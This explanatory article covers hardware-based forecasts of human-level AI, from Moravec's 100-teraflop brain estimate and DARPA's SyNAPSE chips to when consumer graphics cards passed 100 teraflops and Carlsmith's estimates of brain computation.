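# 100-Teraflop Home Computers, IBM's SyNAPSE Project and AI Timelines

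## Why did forecasters watch home computers and brain-like chips?

Human-level AI is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a typical human. Around 2010, several forecasters used computer hardware to estimate when it would become feasible. They started with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does, then extended the trend in computer speeds to find the year when an affordable machine would match the brain. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used brain estimates and hardware growth, along with possible ways of creating the software, to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

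Forecasters watched home computers because they were heading towards 100 trillion operations a second, a classic estimate of the brain's speed. They also watched the neuromorphic chips that IBM and others were developing under SyNAPSE, a US military research programme. The circuits in these chips follow the organisation of a nervous system.

### How to read a computer's speed

Forecasters in this debate usually measure computer speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as 1.5 × 2.25. As a speed, a teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s, so 100 teraflops is 10^14 FLOP/s, or 100 trillion operations a second. A petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) is ten times that.

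A computer's speed in teraflops is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. Scientific programs often use 64 bits (double precision). Single precision uses 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits, and half precision uses 16, enough for about three. Lower precision needs smaller circuits for each operation and moves less data, so the same chip can be several times faster at 16 bits than at 64.

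Manufacturers tend to advertise peak speed, which is the number of arithmetic units times the operations each can do per clock tick times the ticks per second. A chip with 1,000 units, each doing two operations per tick at a billion ticks per second, has a peak speed of 2 teraflops. Sustained speed is what a real program gets out of the chip, and it is always lower, sometimes far lower, mostly because data does not reach the arithmetic units in time.

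The limit here is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. Suppose the 2-teraflop chip can read 100 billion bytes a second, and a program adds two long lists of single-precision numbers. Each addition needs two four-byte numbers, so the memory can supply at most 12.5 billion additions a second, less than 1 percent of the chip's peak. Multiplying two large matrices (square tables of numbers) requires far less reading per operation. With n rows and n columns, it takes about 2n^3 operations on only 2n^2 input numbers, or n operations for every number read. If the chip can store the numbers it is reusing on the chip itself, it can run near its peak. Matrix multiplication is also most of the computation in a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units.

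A machine can be good at arithmetic but bad at moving data, or the reverse. In *Brain performance in TEPS*, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compared brains with computers on communication alone. It used a benchmark that measures how fast a machine moves information internally.

Forecasters watched home computers because of graphics cards. These cards began as add-ons for drawing images, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for millions of pixels. Their chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs, therefore have hundreds or thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to long and varied chains of instructions. By 2009 programmers were also using graphics cards for many tasks other than graphics.

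### Where the 100 teraflops came from

The figure goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who stated it in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) rather than FLOP/s. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, scaled up from the computing needed to match the retina and put the human brain at about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of his own forecasts, gives his first estimate as 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the later figure.

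An instruction is any very basic step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory, and so not every instruction is a FLOP. Katja Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's number with a rule that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had fitted to real computers:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

Here MFLOPS means millions of FLOP/s. For 100 million MIPS, the rule gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 30 teraflops. The familiar "100 teraflops" is thus a rough conversion, about three times too high if the rule holds. That factor doesn't include any error in the brain estimate itself.

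Moravec's best-known comparison of home computers with the brain is in *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), which people often date to 2009 because the magazine put it online on 23 March of that year. He estimated that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of his figure for the brain, and wrote that the gap would close in "only about 20 or 30 years" at the pace of the time.

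A factor of 10,000 is a little over 13 doublings, so closing that gap in 20 to 30 years requires a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Moravec's own examples fit that rate. The original version of the article, Moravec (1999), in *Rise of the Robots*, credited a $1,600 Apple laptop with more than 500 MIPS, and the 2008 version credited a $1,099 one with about 10,000. That is a twentyfold gain in eight or nine years, or a doubling roughly every two years. This is slower than the yearly doubling at a given price that he reported for the 1990s, and he wrote that cost reductions had abated since 1990. Grace noticed that he had lengthened his forecast, but knew of no evidence for such a slowdown.

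In December 2009, Shane Legg (2009) gave a very different figure for a home machine in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, putting a PC with two high-end graphics cards at around 10^13 FLOP/s. Legg was then a researcher at University College London and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. His figure was for SGEMM, the standard routine for multiplying matrices in single precision, which is close to the best case for a graphics card. He did not name the cards or describe a test, so the figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

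Moravec's home computer did about 10^10 instructions a second and Legg's PC about 10^13 FLOP/s. This thousandfold difference arose mostly because the two men counted different things, since two years of progress is far too little to explain it. Moravec counted general-purpose instructions on an ordinary laptop's processor, while Legg counted 32-bit arithmetic on a pair of expensive cards that most households did not own. This choice greatly affects a forecast. Grace later estimated that price-performance, the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys, grew about tenfold every four years. At that rate, a machine like Legg's would reach 100 teraflops in about four years and one like Moravec's in about sixteen.

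Graphics cards also took forecasters by surprise. J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and nanotechnology, had predicted in a 2007 book that a machine on Moravec's scale would cost $1,000 around 2020. Two years later, in a post for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, he wrote that he had not accounted for graphics cards. A card costing roughly $500 now delivered a couple of teraflops, and he thought this put a brain-scale machine within a hobbyist's reach. His threshold was about 30 teraflops, a figure between Moravec's two estimates, rather than 100. Reaching that speed would still take about 16 cards, costing $8,000 before the rest of the computer, and the estimate ignores every requirement other than speed.

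### Why the price mattered

Moravec watched home computers, even though supercomputers were always far ahead of them, because he thought AI research would have to wait until the necessary power became affordable. For him, that meant a machine costing about $1,000. The largest experimental supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his brain estimate, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no point in using such a machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

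Grace disputed Moravec's $1,000 threshold. She argued that a computer that runs for three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth around $1 million, so somebody should be willing to build one long before the price falls to $1,000. This assumes the machine works around the clock (about 26,000 hours in three years). Her threshold is 1,000 times higher than Moravec's, which makes the expected date a bit over a decade earlier, even under the same assumptions about brains and chips.

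Commercial reasons aside, desktops also mattered because cheap machines let more people try ideas. In October 2009 Legg gave a talk in London whose closing scenario assumed petaflop desktop computers by the early 2020s. Wood (2009), who recounted the talk in a blog post, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, called this assumption a fairly modest extrapolation of current trends. In the scenario as he reported it, many research groups would by then be working on brain-like designs, and those with promising results would get access to the supercomputers of the day. On this account, researchers would find the method on desktops and then scale it up on supercomputers.

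Such extrapolations rely on hardware inertia (not a standard term), the tendency of hardware to keep improving along its existing path because companies commit to designs, factories and investment years ahead. For example, the first two points after 2010 on Legg's chart of supercomputer speeds represented machines that were already partly built.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Brains compute differently from graphics cards. A neuron, or nerve cell, adds up the signals it receives and sends a pulse to other neurons when the total is high enough. The pulse crosses junctions called synapses, and the strength of each synapse determines how much the pulse affects the receiving neuron. Those strengths change as an animal learns, so a synapse stores information and takes part in computation in the same place. A human brain is usually estimated to have about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion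 synapses.

Conventional computers store data and process it in separate places. In this design, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, a processor fetches numbers from memory, works on them and sends the results back. Moving data back and forth takes energy and time, which is why memory bandwidth often limits a program's speed. Designers of neuromorphic chips try to avoid this movement by placing memory beside the computing units throughout the chip.

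SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics) was an attempt by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to reach the scale of a brain with brain-like chips. History of Information's *The SyNAPSE Neuromorphic Machine Technology Project Begins* dates the first funding, which went to HRL Laboratories, Hewlett-Packard and IBM, to 2008. The goal was a system with 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses that would fit into two litres and draw less than a kilowatt, according to the blog post *DARPA’s 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* (2010).

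Moravec and DARPA both use the number 10^14, but for different quantities. Moravec's figure is a rate, in instructions per second, while DARPA's is a count of synapses. A chip system with 100 trillion synapses therefore does not run at 100 teraflops in any useful sense.

Writers at the time mostly discussed one kind of hardware or the other. Moravec's article, Hall's post and Legg's review leave SyNAPSE out. *DARPA’s 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* is about SyNAPSE and other DARPA programmes. Its author expected human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence) to arrive sooner because of memristors, an argument that does not involve home computers. Memristors are components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so they might be able to stand in for synapses.

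Discussions of home computers and brain-like chips sometimes partly overlapped. In late 2010 the Foresight Institute passed on notes by the technology blogger Brian Wang about MoNETA, a DARPA-funded project to build a virtual animal that learns to find its way around a virtual world. Its designers planned to use memristors for the synapses and ordinary processors and graphics cards for the neurons. This design combined the two technologies in one machine, but it wasn't a forecast based on home computers.

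A reader of Legg's review objected that a brain runs on about 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the path hardware was taking. Legg answered that a processor core's energy use rises with the square of its clock frequency. At a tenth of the frequency, each core uses a hundredth of the energy, so 100 slow cores use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times the work, if the task divides well. Neurons fire hundreds of times a second, while a processor's clock ticks billions of times. Legg thought graphics cards were moving towards the brain's way of computing, with many orders of magnitude still to go. None of these texts presents SyNAPSE and the home computer as a pair of routes to human-level AI.

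Either route, if it succeeded, would produce hardware on the scale of a brain, but forecasters disagreed about what would follow. Moravec expected abilities to rise with computing power. He said it would count against this view if robots still lacked particular human or animal skills once they had enough power to match the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom the Foresight Institute quoted alongside Moravec, expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020 and the software to follow by 2029. Legg thought the obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and was unlikely to be computing power any longer. According to Hall, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky kept insisting that the computers of the day were already fast enough.

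Grace described two extremes. At one extreme, the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, and human-level AI appears almost as soon as somebody has enough hardware and puts some effort into the software. At the other, the brain depends on algorithmic secrets that no realistic amount of hardware can replace, so knowing when machines will match the brain's speed is almost no help in predicting human-level AI. She expected the truth to lie somewhere in between, with hardware and software both helping. The closer it is to the first extreme, the more useful hardware trends are for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

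## When did home computers reach 100 teraflops?

By the measure closest to Legg's, home computers reached 100 teraflops in October 2022, when a PC with two of the best graphics cards available could first pass that speed in single precision. Other reasonable measures give dates from December 2017 to January 2025. Most home computers still fall far short of 100 teraflops in single precision.

### What the 2009 figure implied

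*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* put a two-card PC at about 10^13 FLOP/s in December 2009. Reaching 10^14 FLOP/s required a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. The expected date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5.0 years | late 2014 |
| 24 months | 6.6 years | mid-2016 |
| 30 months | 8.3 years | spring 2018 |

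The middle row uses the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Legg's starting figure of "around 10^13" was also imprecise. If his PC ran at 5 teraflops, which that figure could include, reaching 100 teraflops would take one more doubling than the table assumes, and every date in it would be 18 to 30 months later.

### Different measures give different dates

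NVIDIA, the largest maker of graphics chips, publishes peak speeds for its cards. Its white paper on the Blackwell chips covers the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series, which first went on sale in 2020, 2022 and 2025. The single-precision figures are easy to check by multiplication. The RTX 5090 has 21,760 arithmetic units, each doing two operations per clock cycle at 2.407 billion cycles a second, which gives 104.8 teraflops.

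| Measure | First to pass 100 teraflops | On sale from | Peak, in teraflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision, one card | Titan V | December 2017 | about 110 |
| Single precision, two cards | Two RTX 4090s | October 2022 | 165.2 |
| Single precision, one card | RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 104.8 |
| Double precision, one card | None yet | – | 1.6 (RTX 5090) |

The earliest date comes from tensor cores, which are built for the matrix multiplication that neural networks require. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds a third, whereas a tensor core does this for a whole block of numbers at once. Low precision also helps a great deal, because the area of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles. A single-precision number has 24 significant bits and a half-precision number has 11, so a single-precision multiplier takes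 up nearly five times as much space as a half-precision one.

The Titan V was a $3,000 card aimed largely at researchers. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card with a similar half-precision peak, followed in September 2018. The peak figures for both cards are approximate. Firmer figures begin in 2020 with the RTX 3090, which had a half-precision peak of 142.3 teraflops.

Even half-precision speed can be measured by a stricter or a looser standard. Multiplying matrices means adding up long lists of products, and a card can keep the running total in either 16 or 32 bits. A 16-bit total loses small contributions. For example, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048, because half precision cannot represent 2,049. Programs that need accurate sums therefore keep the total in 32 bits, which halves the speed on NVIDIA's gaming cards. By this stricter standard, the RTX 3090 peaks at only 71.2 teraflops, and the RTX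 4090 was the first of these gaming cards to pass 100, with 165.2.

The product page for NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090 lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations a second), 32 times the card's single-precision peak. Using half precision on the tensor cores multiplies the single-precision figure by four. Cutting each number to 8 bits doubles the result, and cutting it to 4 bits doubles it again. The last doubling comes from sparsity, which lets the card skip some multiplications by zero if a programmer has arranged the network's numbers in a suitable pattern. None of this speeds up the 32-bit arithmetic that Legg was counting.

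At the other extreme, the RTX 5090 runs double-precision (64-bit) programs at 1/64 of its single-precision speed. NVIDIA includes just enough double-precision units for such programs to work correctly. For a scientist who needs 64-bit numbers, the best gaming card is about 60 times too slow to count as a 100-teraflop machine.

The two-card row is the closest match to Legg's single-precision figure. Two RTX 3090s reached only 71.2 teraflops in 2020, and two RTX 4090s reached 165.2 in October 2022. The 2022 date holds even if Legg meant sustained speed, because two 4090s would pass 100 teraflops in a program that reached just 61 percent of their peak. A single RTX 5090 would have to run at over 95 percent of its peak, which real programs rarely manage, so the 2025 date applies largely to theoretical peak speed.

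October 2022 is about four and a half years later than the slowest of the three extrapolations. Part of the delay is due to new cards being released only about every two years. A smooth line from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090 crosses the two-card threshold in mid-2021, more than a year before anyone could buy the hardware. The rest is due to slower growth. Going from 10 to 165 teraflops in just under 13 years is a doubling every 3.2 years, or every 2.5 years if Legg's PC started at 5 teraflops.

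The 2009 trend appears to hold only because the measure changed from 32-bit to 16-bit precision. The half-precision (16-bit) date, December 2017, looks much better for the trend because it falls within the table's range.

### The typical home machine

Few households own the fastest card on sale. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, surveys its users' PCs every month. In November 2026 the most common graphics card was the RTX 5070, found in 3.68 percent of surveyed systems, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. Its single-precision peak is 30.9 teraflops. It had been level with the RTX 3060 a month earlier, according to Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026). The RTX 3060 is five years old and has a peak of about 13 teraflops.

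The survey also puts a rough upper limit on RTX 4090 ownership. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory, and all 24-gigabyte cards together, including the older RTX 3090, had a share of 2.32 percent, according to *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ITHome. That share had fallen by more than half in a month, while the share of 8-gigabyte cards had risen by 8 percentage points to 35 percent. A change in the sample or in Valve's counting is a better explanation than ITHome's, which is that new mainstream cards are spreading quickly, because owners are unlikely to have replaced so many cards in a month. The shares are therefore good only for rough comparisons. They probably also make home computers look faster than they are, because people who play PC games buy better hardware than most households.

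Consoles are slower still. The PlayStation 5 (2020) has a single-precision peak of about 10 teraflops, the Xbox Series X (2020) about 12, and the PlayStation 5 Pro (2024) about 17.

An ordinary gaming PC can already exceed 100 teraflops by the looser half-precision measure. The RTX 5070, a mid-range card, has a half-precision peak of 123.5 teraflops when it adds up results in 16 bits, but only 61.7 when it adds them up in 32 bits. Its single-precision peak is less than a third of 100 teraflops.

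The single-precision performance of mid-range cards is improving slowly. The RTX 3070 of 2020 had a peak of 20.3 teraflops, the RTX 4070 of 2023 had 29.1 and the RTX 5070 of 2025 has 30.9. Peak performance therefore rose by about half in a little over four years, which is a doubling every seven years. At that pace, cards of this class would reach 100 teraflops around 2037, although three cards are few data points to base a forecast on and a better manufacturing process could easily change the date.

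NVIDIA's choices explain some of this. The RTX 5070 has nearly twice as many transistors as the RTX 3070 on a chip a third smaller, but only 4 percent more single-precision units. Most of the gain in speed came from a faster clock. A larger chip could have held more units but would have cost more.

### How fast price-performance has improved

*Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, is the most thorough measurement of computing speed per dollar. It uses prices and peak single-precision speeds for 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes a little over eight years, twice as long as Grace estimated in 2015.

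The rate varies with the choice of cards. For the best card available each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. For 26 models that AI researchers often used, it was 2.07 years, but Epoch AI thinks this is partly because laboratories moved to better cards, rather than because the cards themselves improved faster. At half precision, the doubling time was 2.30 years, which is not meaningfully different from the single-precision figure.

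Epoch AI also estimated the growth of speed alone, which is more relevant to Legg's PC. The peak speed of top cards took 8.9 years to rise tenfold (interval 8 to 11 years). At that rate, a machine that started at 10 teraflops in December 2009 would reach 100 around the end of 2018, or by late 2020 at the slow end of the range. The actual two-card date was later still, which again suggests that Legg's starting figure was somewhat high, though a gap between products also contributed.

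AI Impacts reached very different results at different times. Grace put the price of computing in 2015 at about $3 per billion FLOP/s. This can't be a price for the peak speed of a gaming card, because Hall's $500 card of 2009 had a couple of teraflops and so cost about 25 cents per billion FLOP/s. Her faster trend therefore describes a different kind of price from Epoch AI's. In 2019 Asya Bergal, also working for AI Impacts, found that graphics cards had a doubling time of 4.4 years in single precision, 3.0 years in half precision, and 1.8 years for half-precision operations that multiply and add in a single step. Epoch AI suspects that the 1.8-year figure comes from too little data, since Bergal's method tracked only the best card at each moment, which left nine data points.

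This disagreement is large for a forecaster. A tenfold improvement takes about four years on Grace's trend, eight on Epoch AI's and almost fifteen on Bergal's for single precision.

Epoch AI's data end in 2021, before the two newest generations, but launch prices give a rough idea of what happened next. The RTX 3090 cost $1,499 at launch, or $42 per teraflop of single precision. The RTX 4090 cost $1,599, or $19 per teraflop. According to The FPS Review, the RTX 5090 launched on 30 January 2025 at $1,999, which is also $19 per teraflop. Price-performance at the top of the range doubled between 2020 and 2022, then did not improve between 2022 and 2025, even before the price rises of 2026.

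Data-centre chips improved faster. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* tracked purchases of AI chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, adjusting for inflation and giving more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The two trends are not fully comparable, because the data-centre study uses a score that combines speed with precision, and much of the progress in AI chips has been in low-precision arithmetic. Still, a forecaster who extends the consumer trend will underestimate the hardware companies use to run AI.

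### Smaller transistors no longer bring free gains

For several decades, shrinking transistors made them switch faster and let them run at a lower voltage, so a chip could hold more of them and run at a higher clock speed while using about the same power. In the mid-2000s voltages nearly stopped falling, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when switched off. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but running them all at full speed now took more power.

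Improvements in NVIDIA's top cards still depend heavily on new manufacturing processes. Samsung made the chip for the RTX 3090, while TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, made the one for the RTX 4090 using a denser process that let NVIDIA fit nearly three times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The RTX 4090 has 56 percent more single-precision units and a 49 percent higher clock speed, which together make it 2.3 times faster.

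The RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090, and its power rating is 28 percent higher. Both cards use the same TSMC process, so NVIDIA got the extra speed by making the chip 23 percent larger and adding a third more arithmetic units, which run at a slightly lower clock speed.

| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-precision peak (teraflops) | 35.6 | 82.6 | 104.8 |
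| Power rating (watts) | 350 | 450 | 575 |
| Watts per teraflop | 9.8 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 628 | 609 | 750 |
| Memory bandwidth (billion bytes a second) | 936 | 1,008 | 1,792 |

The card that took a single chip past 100 teraflops was no more efficient than the one before it. Making chips larger and giving them more power can add speed only for so long, because standard chipmaking equipment can't print a single chip much larger than about 850 square millimetres and a household socket can supply only so much power. Two RTX 5090s alone can draw 1,150 watts, close to what an ordinary American circuit can safely supply for hours at a time. The computer maker Puget Systems warns on its *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* page that the extra power makes machines with several cards much harder to build. This directly affects Legg's measure, because a PC with two top cards was expensive in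 2009 and is now also difficult to power and cool.

In the white paper, NVIDIA describes Moore's law as "coming to an end". For games, it proposes calculating fewer pixels in the traditional way and having a neural network generate the rest. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to say Moore's law is ending, as it sells the cards that run these networks. But the approach also gives it less reason to increase single-precision speed, since games can look better and run more smoothly without that increase.

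### Data centres are outbidding home buyers

Gaming was once central to NVIDIA's business, but it now accounts for a small part of its sales. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its Edge Computing division brought in the other $8.2 billion, or 7 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

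NVIDIA no longer publishes an exact figure for gaming. It changed its accounts in the quarter to April 2026, and Our World in Data (2026) worked out that Edge Computing combines gaming with several other lines, including professional graphics, so the 7 percent is an upper limit for gaming. A year earlier, when NVIDIA still listed gaming separately, gaming brought in $4.3 billion and data centres $51.2 billion, as reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. Gaming was then 7.5 percent of the company's revenue.

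Consumer graphics cards and AI chips also compete for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. AI chips use a form called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make from the same silicon wafers and sell for about 30 percent more, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. Three companies produce roughly 90 percent of the world's DRAM, and they have been moving production towards the more profitable kind. Engadget cites a projection that AI data centres will use about 70 percent of the DRAM supply in 2026, and a JP Morgan forecast that DRAM prices will have risen by 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026.

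NVIDIA is securing supply far in advance. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. Tom's Hardware attributes most of the increase to multi-year memory contracts.

Home buyers now pay much more for graphics cards as a result. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) recorded the price of the cheapest card in stock for each model in ten countries and found a rise of 35 percent in three months. UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК*, a Ukrainian news report on the same survey, adds that cards cost on average 44 percent more than at launch. Prices rose most for top-end cards, with the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States going from $6,890 in September to $9,400 in October.

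The price of the RTX 5090 later fell. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reports the card on sale at a large American retailer from $6,599, still more than three times its launch price. A buyer of a top card in late 2026 therefore pays $63 per teraflop, up from $42 for the RTX 3090 in 2020. A complete PC with an RTX 5090 cost $7,999 in the Cyber Monday sales, according to TechRadar's *The Nvidia RTX 5090 Founder's Edition costs $8,000*. This is eight times the $1,000 that Moravec thought a brain-scale machine should cost. The second-best card, the 56-teraflop RTX 5080, has risen less. Its price has doubled from $999 at launch in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*.

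Supply may tighten further. UA.News' *Nvidia will cut production of graphics processors for gaming graphics cards* reports a claim from an industry forum that NVIDIA will cut shipments of gaming chips by 20 to 30 percent between November 2026 and January 2027. NVIDIA has not commented on this rumour. Stronger evidence comes from the chairman of SK Hynix, one of the three large memory makers, who expects output to fall about 20 percent short of demand until at least 2030. But the head of the computer maker Acer thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheaper Chinese memory arrives, and some South Korean analysts predict a glut in 2029.

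In October 2026, amid rumours that NVIDIA was discontinuing the RTX 5090, Tom's Hardware's *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* reported that no replacement was expected before 2028. If that is right, the peak speed of the best gaming card will have stayed at about 105 teraflops for at least three years.

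## Does a human brain do more computing than 100 teraflops?

The human brain probably does more computing than 100 teraflops, though the uncertainty is very large. The most thorough study gives a central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times the classic figure of 100 teraflops, with a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. Other published estimates go as high as 10^43.

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He compared four methods and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. His background is in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and he calls his numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations.

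A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can count its FLOP/s directly. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task a brain can do. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying a steel one. The builder might work out that 100,000 bricks could replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Estimates based on the brain likewise give an amount that should be enough, and the minimum may be much lower.

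### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec reached 10^14 by starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement and sends the results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Robot vision programs do something similar, which gave Moravec a way to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions:

- The retina makes about a million detections per image and handles about ten images a second, or 10 million detections a second.
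- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. The factor of 100,000 compares their volumes, while a later version that the Foresight Institute quoted compares their weights and uses 75,000. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his lower first estimate, 10^13, came from scaling up by the number of neurons. The neuron counts he gave in 1998, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, differ by a factor of only 1,000 and would give 10^12. The same measurement of the retina therefore gives answers a hundredfold apart, depending on whether computing grows with the amount of tissue or the number of cells.

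The figure for the retina is also uncertain. It works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each output fibre, while modern neural networks that predict how individual retinal cells respond to images use at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, about 10,000 times as much. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher number. A network that accurately predicts a cell's behaviour may do much more arithmetic than the cell's job requires.

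Moravec knew that 1,000 instructions a second were probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that very efficient programs would reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each one.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that processed moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer could, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took the close contest as support for his estimate. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain performed 10^17 operations per second, an efficiency of about 1 in 30,000 would explain the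 result equally well.

Other researchers have scaled up from different parts of the brain. Carlsmith reports that Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. The simulation needed 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron, which comes to 10^15 a second for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Kurzweil also got 10^14 from a model of how the brain locates sounds. These estimates are close to Moravec's, but like his, they assume that the rest of the brain resembles the part that was modeled.

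### Counting synapses

Most estimates start from synapses. When a neuron fires, its pulse, or spike, reaches thousands of synapses, and a computer would have to work out the effect at each one:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

The top and bottom rows below use the ends of Carlsmith's ranges. The two middle rows show how easily other plausible inputs change the answer.

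| Synapses | Spikes a second | FLOPs per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 0.3 | 10 | about 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron.

The average firing rate has changed more than any other input. Bostrom assumed about 100 spikes a second in his 1998 estimate of 10^17 operations a second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrical recordings may exaggerate the average, because researchers tend to pick up the most active cells.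 Carlsmith therefore uses 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which would cut Bostrom's figure by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

The number of FLOPs per spike depends on what a synapse does. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can do this with one addition. In reality the effect builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the researcher Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs for this. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 more than covers this. He thinks learning would also take no more than about 100 FLOPs per spike, but he considers this one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

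All of this assumes that the computer does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, even one FLOP per update requires between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s.

### The answer depends on the level of detail

A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. Artificial neural networks use a very simple rule for this, which needs about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain if the computer applies it every 10 milliseconds. A more realistic model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOPs per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than necessary and expects many computational neuroscientists would agree.

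Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom explored a much wider range in a 2008 report on whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Carlsmith gives these figures from it:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Multiple of 100 teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 | 10 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10,000 |
| The chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 | 10^11 |
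| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^13 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^29 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, participants seemed to agree that the level of detail needed lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. But people who attend such a workshop are not a representative sample of neuroscientists. The estimates are also rough, and Carlsmith points out that the figure of 10^18 for spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the method used elsewhere in the report.

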